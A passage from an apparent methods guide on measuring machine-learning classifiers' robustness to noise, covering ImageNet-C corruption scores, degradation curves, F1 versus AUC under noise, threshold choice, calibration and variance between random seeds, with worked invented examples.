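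Many noise tests follow the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, which cover 1,000 classes of object. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation. Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of the whole set. Because researchers download the finished images, every model is tested on the same random draws. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also contains a little compression damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and supply four others for development.

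They summarise the results with the corruption error (CE). For a corruption c, it adds up a model's error rates E at the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE_c = Σ E_(s,c) / Σ E_(s,c)^AlexNet

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, as a percentage, and a lower value is better. The relative form subtracts each model's clean error first, so it measures the loss instead of the level:

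Relative CE_c = Σ (E_(s,c) − E_clean) / Σ (E_(s,c)^AlexNet − E_clean^AlexNet)

A model can have a better CE than AlexNet but a worse relative CE. On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 88.6%. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has a CE of 80% there, so its average error is about 71%. On clean images, AlexNet's error is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. The noise therefore raises AlexNet's error by 45 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 47, which gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of 104%. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images mainly because it makes fewer on clean ones.

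An average over corruptions can give too much weight to one kind of robustness if several of the corruptions are similar. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained networks on one corruption at a time and checked whether this helped against the others. The three kinds of noise, the four kinds of blur and pixelation overlapped strongly with each other, so eight of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C test related skills. Four models designed or known to resist corruption improved on a standard ResNet-50 by 10 to 22 points on these eight but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven. Three of the four did worse than the standard model when a plain border or square covered part of the image, which ImageNet-C doesn't test. A sensor benchmark with five versions of white noise and one of electrode loss would similarly give too much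 weight to white noise.

### What an average over severities hides

The corruption error uses only the sum of the five error rates. In this invented example, two models have the same clean accuracy of 0.95 and the same average under noise:

| Severity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |

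A and B have identical CE and relative CE. If sensor noise never exceeds severity 3, B is clearly the better choice. If it sometimes reaches severity 4, B may fail with no warning at lower severities, while A's performance will already have declined visibly.

The tie also depends on which levels the tester includes. In *SwordBench* (2026), the image model CLIP visibly lost accuracy only from severity 3 of Gaussian noise and severity 4 of shot noise. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the object is often no longer recognisable. Leaving out that level in the invented example raises A's average to 0.75 and B's to 0.81, so B now appears more robust.

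Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, found this problem in ImageNet-C. They measured visual change on a scale from 0, the original image, to 1, no visual information left, and divided the scale into 40 bins. Depending on the corruption, ImageNet-C's images filled only 33% to 59% of the bins. For Gaussian noise, the milder half of the scale was almost empty. Shen and colleagues instead drew the corruption settings at random from a continuous range, fitted a smooth curve that can only fall, and used the area under it as the score. Two versions of the NoisyMix network had almost the same accuracy under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but different scores with this method, and the ranking of another pair of networks reversed.

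The area under a curve is still an average, so it cannot separate A from B if their curves enclose the same area. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of models that estimate one physical quantity from other sensors, therefore also reports the severity at which a model first does no better than always predicting the training average. Other measures of a curve's shape serve the same purpose, but the simplest solution is to publish the score at every noise level.

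### A high quantile and a fitted curve

Averaging over noise draws can hide the ones that cause large errors. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) instead report the error that 95% of draws stay below at each noise level. They tested small neural networks on five datasets, including three classification tasks (MNIST handwritten digits, breast cancer and heart disease). The noise on each numeric input has a standard deviation of σ times that input's standard deviation, and σ rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step, they draw the noise repeatedly and compute the network's error for each draw.

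For classifiers, the error is a form of the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. The score uses no threshold, so its curve can differ in shape from the F1 curve.

Estimating a 95% quantile takes many more draws than estimating an average. Five draws have only a 23% chance of including one beyond the true quantile, and it takes 59 draws to raise that chance to 95%. The quantile also describes the error over a whole test set, so it doesn't show how badly the noise might affect one patient. If the noise is independent from case to case, the random variation largely averages out over a big test set, and the quantile ends up close to the average.

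Levene and Harris divide the quantile by the clean error and fit a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that people often use to describe growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

Here d is the level at the bottom, a the level at the top, b the steepness, and c the noise level at which the error grows fastest. The fit also gives a "knee", the point of sharpest bend before c, which marks the end of the slow initial rise. When all numeric inputs receive noise, the results for the three classifiers are:

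| Dataset | Clean error | σ at the knee | σ at which the error doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Breast cancer | 0.020 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Heart disease | 0.106 | 0.16 | not reached by 1.0 |

The clean error has to appear next to the ratio in the last column, because dividing by the clean error penalises accurate models, much as the relative CE penalises ResNet-50. The ratio alone makes the MNIST network look fragile and the heart disease network very robust, even though twice the MNIST error is only 0.027, about a quarter of the heart disease network's error on clean data.

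The curves fit closely, with an R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) above 0.99 in every case. Even so, not every fitted number is meaningful, so a fitted curve can summarize the measured points but not replace them. For breast cancer, the fitted parameters put the knee at σ = −0.04, an impossible noise level, and Levene and Harris list it as 0. The fitted curve therefore has no slow initial rise within the tested range. For one of the two non-classification datasets, the fitted top is 242 times the clean error and the steepest point is at σ = 0.97, at the edge of the tested range. That top is a guess about noise levels that Levene and Harris did not test.

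### Testing for a downward trend

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, ask a simpler question: does the score fall at all? Their classifier is a language model, GPT-5-mini, which reads rows of a table as text and predicts the label of each. Before the test rows, it sees 20 examples with their correct labels. Khomiakov and Frellsen add Gaussian noise to the numeric columns at a series of SNRs, run each level five times, and fit a straight line through all the accuracies:

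accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × noise level + random error

The noise level is 40 minus the SNR in decibels, so β₁ is the change in accuracy for each extra decibel of noise. A one-sided test at the 5% level checks whether β₁ is below zero. The test was run twice per dataset, once with independent noise in each column and once with noise correlated in the same way as the data.

Accuracy declined significantly in only 49 of 138 classification tasks, 32 under both kinds of noise and 17 under just one. Even 49 may be too high, because two tests at the 5% level could together flag up to 14 of 138 tasks by chance if noise had no effect on any of them. In contrast, accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets when Khomiakov and Frellsen added typing errors and removed words.

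Some researchers treat a missing decline as a warning, because a model whose answers are no worse after heavy damage to its input may be relying on memorised associations or on quirks of the dataset. Mohammadi and Zarei instead label a detector robust to a setting when its F1 does not fall materially and its certainty does not fall significantly. A flat curve can therefore count for or against a model, and the tester needs more information to decide which.

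### What a flat curve can mean

The most welcome explanation is that the model copes with the noise, as EEGNet does with mains hum.

Another possibility is that the noise falls on inputs that the model does not use. Khomiakov and Frellsen give the language model at most ten columns to keep the text short. Accuracy declined in 23 of the 48 tasks with ten columns or fewer but in only one of the 17 with more than 50. The ten visible columns in a large table may contain little useful information, in which case adding noise to them would have little effect on accuracy. In a task that used EEG to predict whether a person's eyes were open, the slope was zero to four decimal places under both kinds of noise, as it would be if the model ignored the measurements. The noise may also miss inputs that the model does use. In Levene and Harris's heart disease data, 19 of the 28 inputs are categories, to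 which they add no noise. This probably explains part of that network's gentle curve.

A small drop in score can also mean that the clean score was already low. EEGWaveNet, another of the detectors in Mohammadi and Zarei's test, had a clean F1 of 0.08 on the Siena recordings because it raised 140 false alarms a day. White noise at 0 dB lowered the F1 to 0.06. That loss of 0.02 is much smaller than EventNet's 0.39, but EEGWaveNet had only 0.08 to lose. Dividing the noisy score by the clean score only partly corrects for this. The ratio of 0.06 to 0.08 is 0.75, but with rounding alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.87. EEGNet had a similarly low clean F1 on the children's recordings and gained 0.03 at 0 dB, which Mohammadi and Zarei attribute to fewer false alarms.

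The accuracy floor is high when most test cases belong to one class. If 90% do, a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy of 0.90 at every noise level. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest a floor effect to explain why accuracy in their text results fell least on IMDB film reviews. IMDB has two classes, so guessing gives 0.5, while the Yelp reviews have five classes and a floor of 0.2. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SST-2, which also consists of two-class film reviews, had the steepest slope of the four datasets. IMDB reviews are much longer, so they probably still contain enough intact words to be classified correctly after noise is added.

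If the score stays flat as noise increases, the tester can investigate why by extending the sweep until no signal is left, for example by replacing the recordings with pure noise. If the score then drops, the model was using the signal, and the flat part of the curve reflects real robustness. If the score still doesn't change, either the model was not using those inputs or it was at its floor from the start, and comparing the clean score with the floor shows which. The tester should also check that the model's raw outputs change when noise is added. If they are identical to the last decimal, the program may be reading a stored clean copy of the data.

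### Why a straight line fits a sudden fall badly

Khomiakov and Frellsen acknowledge that a linear slope can miss declines that are not linear. An invented example shows how large the error can be. A model's accuracy is 0.90 at four noise levels and falls to 0.50 at the fifth:

| SNR | Accuracy | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 30 dB | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 dB | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10 dB | 0.90 | 0.74 |
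| 0 dB | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The line falls by 0.08 at every step, so it shows a drop in performance at 10 and 20 dB where there is none, and makes the collapse at 0 dB look like the end of a slow decline. A model that really lost 0.08 per step would have the same slope.

The significance test can also mislead. With one run per level, the test statistic is −1.73, and it would have to be below −2.35 to be significant at the 5% level. The test would therefore fail to detect the model's loss of 0.40, because it treats the line's poor fit as random scatter. Five identical runs per level change the statistic to −4.80, which is highly significant, but the line fits just as poorly.

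The result also depends on which noise levels are tested. If the tester had stopped at 10 dB, the slope would have been zero. Paired comparisons between each level and the clean run require no assumption about the shape of the curve. However, five comparisons need a stricter significance threshold than one, such as 1% each instead of 5%. In this example, the paired changes would be zero at 30, 20 and 10 dB and −0.40 at 0 dB, so the tester would know to add levels between 10 and 0 dB.

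## Why F1 and AUC fall at different noise levels

F1 can fall sharply at noise levels that barely change AUC. A hypothetical detector shows why. Its outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for negative cases and 3 for positive cases. Five percent of cases are positive, and the detector flags every case with an output above a fixed threshold of 2.

Suppose that sensor noise adds an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation s to each output. This is exact for a detector that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and approximate for a neural network. In the weighted sum, white noise of standard deviation σ on every input gives s = σ√(Σw²), where the w are the weights. With this noise, the two means stay at 0 and 3, and both variances rise from 1 to 1 + s².

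### Noise that blurs the outputs

A random positive output exceeds a random negative one by 3 on average, and the difference has a variance of 2(1 + s²). AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(3 / √(2(1 + s²)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. F1 depends on the recall r and on the false positive rate f, the share of negative cases that the detector flags:

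r = Φ(1 / √(1 + s²))

f = 1 − Φ(2 / √(1 + s²))

Among 10,000 cases, 500 are positive and 9,500 negative, which gives these results:

| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.673 |
| False positive rate | 0.023 | 0.079 | 0.186 |
| True positives | 421 | 380 | 336 |
| False positives | 216 | 747 | 1,763 |
| Precision | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
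| AUC | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

At s = 1, for example, the detector misses 120 positives, and F1 is 2 × 380 / (2 × 380 + 747 + 120) = 0.47. F1 has fallen by more than a third from its clean value, while AUC has fallen by about a twentieth.

The reason is easier to see if F1 is written in terms of the two rates and k, the number of negative cases for each positive one:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + kf)

Here k is 19. Between s = 0 and s = 1, the false positive rate rises by only 0.056, but F1's denominator multiplies that rise by 19. The denominator grows from 2.27 to 3.25, which lowers F1 far more than the small loss of recall does. AUC has no such multiplier because it compares one positive with one negative at a time, however many there are of each.

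If half of the cases were positive, k would be 1, and the same detector would have an F1 of 0.90, 0.83 and 0.72 at the three noise levels, which is close to the decline in AUC. F1 falls early here because positives are rare. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for precision. In its simulation, a classifier's precision is 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99, while its recall and false positive rate stay the same.

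This matters for any noise sweep on a balanced test set. Kurosawa's fibre recordings contain equal numbers of quiet and earthquake windows, but a cable in continuous use records quiet windows almost all the time. An F1 from the balanced set would be far too high for such a cable. If testers publish r and f at each noise level, readers can calculate F1 for their own k.

### Noise that shrinks the outputs

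Noise can also reduce F1 without changing the order of the outputs. If noise halves every output of the clean detector, negative outputs have a mean of 0 and positive outputs a mean of 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. AUC stays at 0.98 because halving two outputs doesn't change which is larger.

The threshold of 2 is now one standard deviation above the average positive case and four above the average negative one. Recall falls from 0.84 to 0.16 and the false positive rate to 0.00003, so

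F1 = 2 × 0.159 / (1 + 0.159 + 19 × 0.00003) = 0.27

This is almost the same F1 as under the blurring noise at s = 2, but the detector makes different errors. With blurred outputs, it flags 2,099 of 10,000 cases, most of them false positives, compared with 637 on clean data. With halved outputs, it flags only 80 cases, 79 of them correctly, and misses 421 of the 500 positives. F1 alone does not show whether a detector is flagging too many cases or too few.

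Real detectors can behave this way. For example, Mohammadi and Zarei found that 100 microvolts of simulated contact noise roughly halves the EEG that reaches the network in SeizureTransformer. More generally, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant. That constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a rare event, that best prediction is a low probability, which would usually be below the threshold.

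### Telling lost information from a misplaced threshold

Halving the threshold as well, from 2 to 1, brings the second detector's F1 back to 0.74. No threshold does the same for the blurred outputs. Choosing the best threshold for each condition gives:

| | AUC | F1 at threshold 2 | Best F1 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| Blurred, s = 1 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 2.8 |
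| Blurred, s = 2 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| Halved | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

A noise sweep should therefore report AUC, F1 at the fixed threshold, and F1 at a threshold re-chosen for each noise level. If AUC and the re-chosen F1 hold steady while F1 at the fixed threshold falls, the threshold is in the wrong place. If all three fall, the noise has made the two classes' scores overlap more, and a new threshold can recover only part of the loss.

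The two F1 values also show how much of the loss has each cause:

loss at the fixed threshold = fall in the best F1 + growth in the gap between best and fixed F1

The second term counts only the growth in the gap because some of the gap may exist without noise. In the example, a threshold of 2 was not quite the best for clean data, so changing it raises F1 by 0.03 before any noise is added. At s = 2, the fall in the best F1 accounts for 0.45 of the total loss of 0.48. When the outputs are halved, the total loss is 0.47, and all of it comes from the threshold.

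The F1 at a re-chosen threshold is useful only for diagnosis, because the operator of a failing sensor rarely has the labelled recordings needed to find a new threshold. The F1 at the fixed threshold still measures how the classifier would perform in use.

AUC can fall even when the sensor data still contain the information needed to tell the classes apart, because a frozen model may use noisy data badly. *Renormaly* (2026), a paper on finding defects in images, distinguishes this problem from a loss of information. Any given set of features has a best possible AUC. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, we can reach it by ranking cases by how many times more probable their features are under one class than under the other.

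*Renormaly* then bounds how far this best possible AUC can have fallen. Take a detector whose AUC drops from 0.95 to 0.80 under new conditions and returns to 0.90 when its developers rebuild its reference set of normal images under those conditions. Two-thirds of the drop was recoverable. If the best possible AUC was originally 0.97, the lost information is at most the detector's original shortfall plus the part of the drop that did not come back:

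(0.97 − 0.95) + (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.07

The best possible AUC is usually unknown, but it cannot exceed 1, so the loss is at most 0.10. In the two-Gaussian example, a tester who has only the output cannot improve the AUC, because ranking cases by the output is already the best ranking.

### Choosing the second threshold

If the tester picks the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test recordings, the measured F1 will be too high, especially when there are few positives. A better method is to add noise to the validation recordings at the same strength as in the test recordings, find the threshold that gives the highest F1 on them, and apply it to the noisy test recordings.

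Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, measured how much a new threshold helps with no change in noise. He trained four kinds of model on 45 classification tasks and compared the usual threshold of 0.5 with the best of 99 thresholds on a separate validation set. The new threshold raised F1 on the test data by 0.059 on average, but the gain depended strongly on how rare positives were:

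| Negatives per positive | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Under 5 | −0.01 |
| 5 to 15 | +0.05 |
| 15 to 40 | +0.12 |
| 40 to 100 | +0.10 |
| Over 100 | +0.04 |

Musayev suggests that the gain shrinks at the bottom of the table because the validation set contains too few positives to locate the threshold reliably. In a noise sweep, F1 with a re-chosen threshold may therefore understate what a better threshold could recover on very rare events. Thirty of the 45 tasks are synthetic, so the exact sizes may not carry over to sensor data. The gains are still large enough that a tester needs the clean gap as a baseline. Without it, the effect of a threshold that was poor from the start would look like an effect of noise.

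A single dataset can also give the wrong impression of a model. On a well-known set of credit-card transactions, a new threshold did not help a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. But across the 45 tasks, random forests gained the most from a new threshold of the four kinds of model, an average of 0.10.

### An apparent gain that came from the threshold

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, tested whether language models can help a simple statistical model predict outcomes in a new population. The baseline was a logistic regression with coefficients pulled toward zero to prevent overfitting. The alternative pulled them toward values that language models suggested. In one experiment, they trained both versions to predict diabetes in patients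 aged 29 or younger and tested them on older patients.

At a threshold of 0.5, the alternative had a higher F1 than the baseline (0.65 compared with 0.56), but their AUCs were nearly the same (0.780 and 0.773). The F1 gain was 0.089, with a 95% interval from 0.039 to 0.143. Diabetes was much more common in the test group than in training (50% compared with 21%), so 0.5 was too high a threshold for both models. The alternative tended to give more extreme probabilities, and more of them happened to exceed 0.5.

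Langseth and colleagues then chose a threshold for each model by cross-validation on only the younger patients. The baseline's threshold became 0.25 and its F1 rose to 0.72, above the 0.65 that the alternative had reached at a threshold of 0.5. With each model at its own threshold, the apparent gain disappeared. The same happened on a second dataset, on heart disease.

Here, a change of population moved the best threshold while the fixed one stayed the same. Sensor noise changes the model's outputs rather than the population, but the comparison fails for the same reason. If one developer has tuned a detector's threshold on clean validation data and another has left it at 0.5, their F1 curves differ partly because of that choice. Testers should use the same procedure to choose each model's threshold on clean data, then keep it fixed throughout the noise sweep.

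Langseth and colleagues conclude that measures without a threshold compare classifiers more reliably when the share of positives changes. That suits their question, which was whether the predicted probabilities had improved. Someone running a detector with a fixed threshold still needs to know how it performs at that threshold.

### What AUC hides

Roberts and colleagues, by contrast, argue against relying on the AUC from test data. Their argument starts from the fact that any strictly increasing change to the outputs leaves the ROC curve identical, which is why AUC stayed at 0.98 when the outputs were halved. For instance, adding 1 to every output of the clean detector would raise its false positive rate at threshold 2 from 0.02 to 0.16 and cut F1 from 0.74 to 0.39, but would not change AUC.

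If the model's outputs have shifted in the test data, it may still reach the recall and false positive rate the developers aimed for, but only at a different threshold. The test ROC curve therefore overstates how well the model would work at the threshold they had set.

Roberts and colleagues also point out that AUC does not show how sensitive a detector is to small errors in the threshold. Even after the threshold for the halved outputs has moved to 1, raising it by 0.25 lowers recall from 0.84 to 0.69. For the original outputs, the same error at threshold 2 lowers recall only to 0.77.

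One recommendation is to keep AUC and add other scores. For one, the tester adds Gaussian noise to the outputs, plots AUC against the noise strength, and divides the area under the plot by the original AUC. This score distinguishes the two detectors that have the same AUC, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces the AUC to 0.93 for the original outputs and 0.83 for the halved ones. Another score compares recall and specificity (the share of negatives correctly left unflagged) between validation and test data at every threshold. At the threshold of 2, halving the outputs changes recall by 0.68. Both scores use outputs that the tester already has.

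These objections apply to noise sweeps that report only AUC. Kurosawa reports only AUC because it needs no threshold and is insensitive to the different shares of positives in the seismic, fibre and machine recordings. CEPHALON's AUC falls only from 0.999 to 0.97 at 0 dB, but its F1 may fall much more. In the two-Gaussian example, F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.64 when AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.97, and it falls much further if the outputs also shift. Kurosawa's results show how well CEPHALON can still rank noisy windows, but not whether an alarm threshold set on clean data would still work.

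### The floors of AUC and F1

AUC has a floor of 0.5, whatever the threshold or the share of positives. F1 has no such universal floor. Suppose that a detector flags a share q of all cases regardless of their true class, and that a share p of cases are positive. Its recall is q and its precision is p, so

F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derive the same formula from counts. Its value for some combinations is:

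| Share of cases flagged | 5% positive | 50% positive | 80% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

F1 approaches a different floor under each kind of noise. As s grows, the blurred outputs spread so widely that half of them lie above any fixed threshold, and F1 approaches 0.09. If the outputs shrink toward zero instead, the detector stops raising alarms and F1 approaches 0. In that case, AUC stays at 0.98 until the outputs are so small that the computer rounds them to the same number.

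Under blurring noise, F1 falls halfway from its clean value to its floor by s = 1.2, while AUC reaches the halfway point to its own floor only at s = 3.1.

The formula rises steadily with q, so an uninformative detector gets its highest F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any share of positives. They studied software that attaches subject labels to medical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853, and they warn that if the features that predict a rare label are lost, the threshold that maximises F1 makes the software attach that label very often. A tester who resets thresholds under heavy noise could likewise end up with a detector that flags everything. Reporting the share of cases flagged alongside the F1 at the new threshold makes this visible.

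They also show that if the outputs are correct probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. In the example, this threshold is a probability of 0.39 on clean data and 0.16 at s = 2. On the original scale, the best threshold rises from 2.3 to 3.7 over the same range, because under noise even an output of 3.7 is weak evidence of a positive case.

### When most cases are positive

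A detector that flags every case has an F1 of 0.89 if 80% of cases are positive, though it has no skill at all. This might happen in a test set made up mostly of faulty machines. The two-Gaussian detector then gives these results:

| | No noise | Blurred, s = 2 | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| F1 at threshold 2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Best F1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

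The best F1 is now the least informative of the three. At s = 2 it has fallen by only 0.07, yet it is within 0.02 of the F1 a detector with no skill can achieve. The threshold that maximizes F1 is then so low that the detector flags 70% of the negative cases. AUC shows the degradation more clearly here, although it fell later than F1 when positives were rare.

The F1 at the fixed threshold also understates how well the detector separates positives from negatives. At s = 2, the detector still ranks a positive above a negative 83% of the time, but its F1 is 0.78, lower than the 0.89 for flagging everything. The F1 is this low because the threshold of 2 is too strict for a population in which most cases are positive.

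The simplest remedy is to compute F1 for the rarer class, which makes the loss easy to see. If the negative cases, which make up 20% of the data, are the ones to be detected, the best F1 falls from 0.87 to 0.56 as noise increases, and flagging every case scores 0.33. When the common class is the one that matters, a report should show the score for flagging every case beside the F1 curve.

### The case for keeping AUC

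AUC measures how well a model separates the two classes, and the harm done by false alarms is a separate question. Van Calster and colleagues make this point in reply to critics, who often argue that AUC makes models look too good when positives are rare, because even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. They find "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", but accept that it does not measure everything that matters and that no particular value makes a model useful.

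Richardson and colleagues tested the criticism by simulation. They drew outputs for three classifiers of different quality from fixed distributions and built sets of 10,000 cases with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive, repeating this 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUC and the ranking of the three stayed the same at every ratio, but F1 at a threshold of 0.5 changed. This is a strong reason to keep AUC for noise sweeps on several datasets, because a difference in F1 between two hospitals may reflect only how often their patients have seizures.

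AUC weights all false positive rates equally, including those no operator would accept. Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers whose ROC curves cross and found that the full AUC did not distinguish them. The area up to a false positive rate of 0.1 showed which one was better at finding positives with few false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues object to partial areas because the tolerable false positive rate depends on how common positives are and how serious each kind of error is. If a sweep already reports recall and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, a partial area adds little.

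### Precision-recall area and calibration

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Like AUC, the area under this curve doesn't require choosing a threshold, but like F1, it depends on the share of positives. For an uninformative model, the area equals that share, which is 0.05 in the main example. The area for the example's classifier falls from 0.85 on clean data to about 0.28 at s = 2, but stays at 0.85 when the outputs are halved. It therefore shows the harm from false positives when positives are rare, and a misplaced threshold doesn't affect it. Richardson and colleagues found no simple correction that makes these areas comparable between datasets with different shares of positives.

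Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model gives each case in a group a probability of 0.3, about 30% of them should be positive. Van Calster and colleagues show why this matters using the ovarian tumour model. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would be advised against the larger operation.

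To examine calibration in the example, the outputs first have to become probabilities. On clean data, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability for an output x:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + 19e^(4.5 − 3x))

The formula gives a case with an output of 3 an 83% probability of being positive. Halving the output to 1.5 lowers that probability to 5%. Over 10,000 cases, of which 500 are positive, the probabilities add up to about 67 expected positives after halving and about 1,650 under blurring noise at s = 2.

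The calibration slope shows the same contrast. To match the real log-odds, the predicted log-odds must be multiplied by this slope and shifted by a constant. The slope is above 1 when the predictions are too close together and below 1 when they are too extreme. Halving the outputs gives a slope of 2, and blurring gives 1/(1 + s²), or 0.2 at s = 2. Correcting the slope and shift makes both sets of probabilities accurate again, but the AUC of the blurred outputs stays at 0.83 because the correction does not change their order.

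Good calibration is not enough by itself, since a model that gave every case in the example a probability of 5% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding positives. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes AUC as the expected performance of an ideally calibrated version of a model. AUC therefore measures the performance a model's ranking could support, and calibration measures how far its actual probabilities are from supporting that performance.

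Poor calibration also doesn't indicate how much a new threshold would help. Across Musayev's tasks, the correlation between a standard measure of calibration error and the gain in F1 was only −0.09, so a tester has to choose a new threshold and measure the gain. Better calibration can even lower F1. The ovarian tumour model underestimated risk, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, recall at the 10% threshold rose but precision and F1 fell. F1 ignores how many unnecessary operations that threshold is meant to allow.

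## How much results vary between random seeds

Two models trained identically except for the random seed usually score almost the same on clean data, but their scores on noisy or otherwise damaged data can differ much more. A gap between the degradation curves of two classifier designs may therefore come from the seeds instead of the designs, and a tester who trains each design only once cannot tell which.

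*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an example from language models. The paper had been comparing training recipes by one score each, which assumes that a recipe gets the same score every time it is run. Changing only the seed moved the scores about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the size of the 1,000-question test. Some of the reported differences were therefore too small to show that one recipe was better than another.

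### Four sources of variation

| Source | What differs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Initial weights and order of the training data | Would the same recipe produce an equally good model again? |
| Noise seed | The random numbers added to the test recordings | Would this model score the same under another sample of equally strong noise? |
| Data split | Which recordings go into training and which into testing | Would the result hold with other recordings in each set? |
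| Finite test set | Which cases happen to be in the test set | How far is the score from the one on unlimited similar recordings? |

A hospital that has bought one frozen detector needs to test it with several noise draws and enough patients, but it doesn't need to know how a retrained version would behave. A researcher who recommends a type of network also has to vary the training seed, because other people will train their own copies.

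Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared several sources of variation in model scores on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. They trained each model 200 times per source, changing only that source. Resampling the data changed the score most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training data. These effects overlap, so the total variance isn't simply the sum of the separate variances.

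Much of the data effect comes from the limited size of the test set. If a classifier is right with probability p on each of n independent cases, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula came close to the spread that Bouthillier and colleagues measured on classification tasks. It gives a standard deviation of 0.024 for an accuracy of 0.90 on 150 windows, the size of Kurosawa's fibre test set. The true uncertainty is larger if windows from the same recording tend to be misclassified together.

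Retraining a model on one fixed split shows only part of the variation in its score, and how much it shows depends on the type of model. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) used simulated data to compare 20 random splits with 20 training runs on a single split. Differences between runs on the same split made up 55% of the random error in the score for a small neural network, but only 1% for an ensemble of 200 randomised decision trees. They made up none of it for ridge regression, which gives the same model every time it is trained on the same split, so retraining it doesn't show how uncertain its score is.

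### Several models, several noise draws each

To separate the training seed from the noise seed, a tester trains several models and tests each of them on several noise draws. Statisticians call this a nested design. In this invented example, five models have these F1 scores at one noise level:

| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
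| C | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The variance between draws is the average of the variances within each row:

noise variance = 0.00032

The variance between the five means is 0.00465. Each mean covers only three draws, so it still contains a third of the noise variance, which the tester subtracts:

training variance = 0.00465 − 0.00032/3 = 0.00454

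The noise draws contribute a standard deviation of 0.018 to a single score, and the training seed contributes 0.067. The training seed accounts for 93% of the score's variance.

With S models and R draws per model, the variance of the overall mean is

training variance / S + noise variance / (S × R)

More draws shrink only the second term. The standard error, the square root of this variance, shows what different designs achieve:

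| Design | Standard error of the mean F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 15 draws | 0.068 |
| 1 model, 1,000 draws | 0.067 |
| 5 models, 3 draws each | 0.030 |
| 15 models, 1 draw each | 0.018 |

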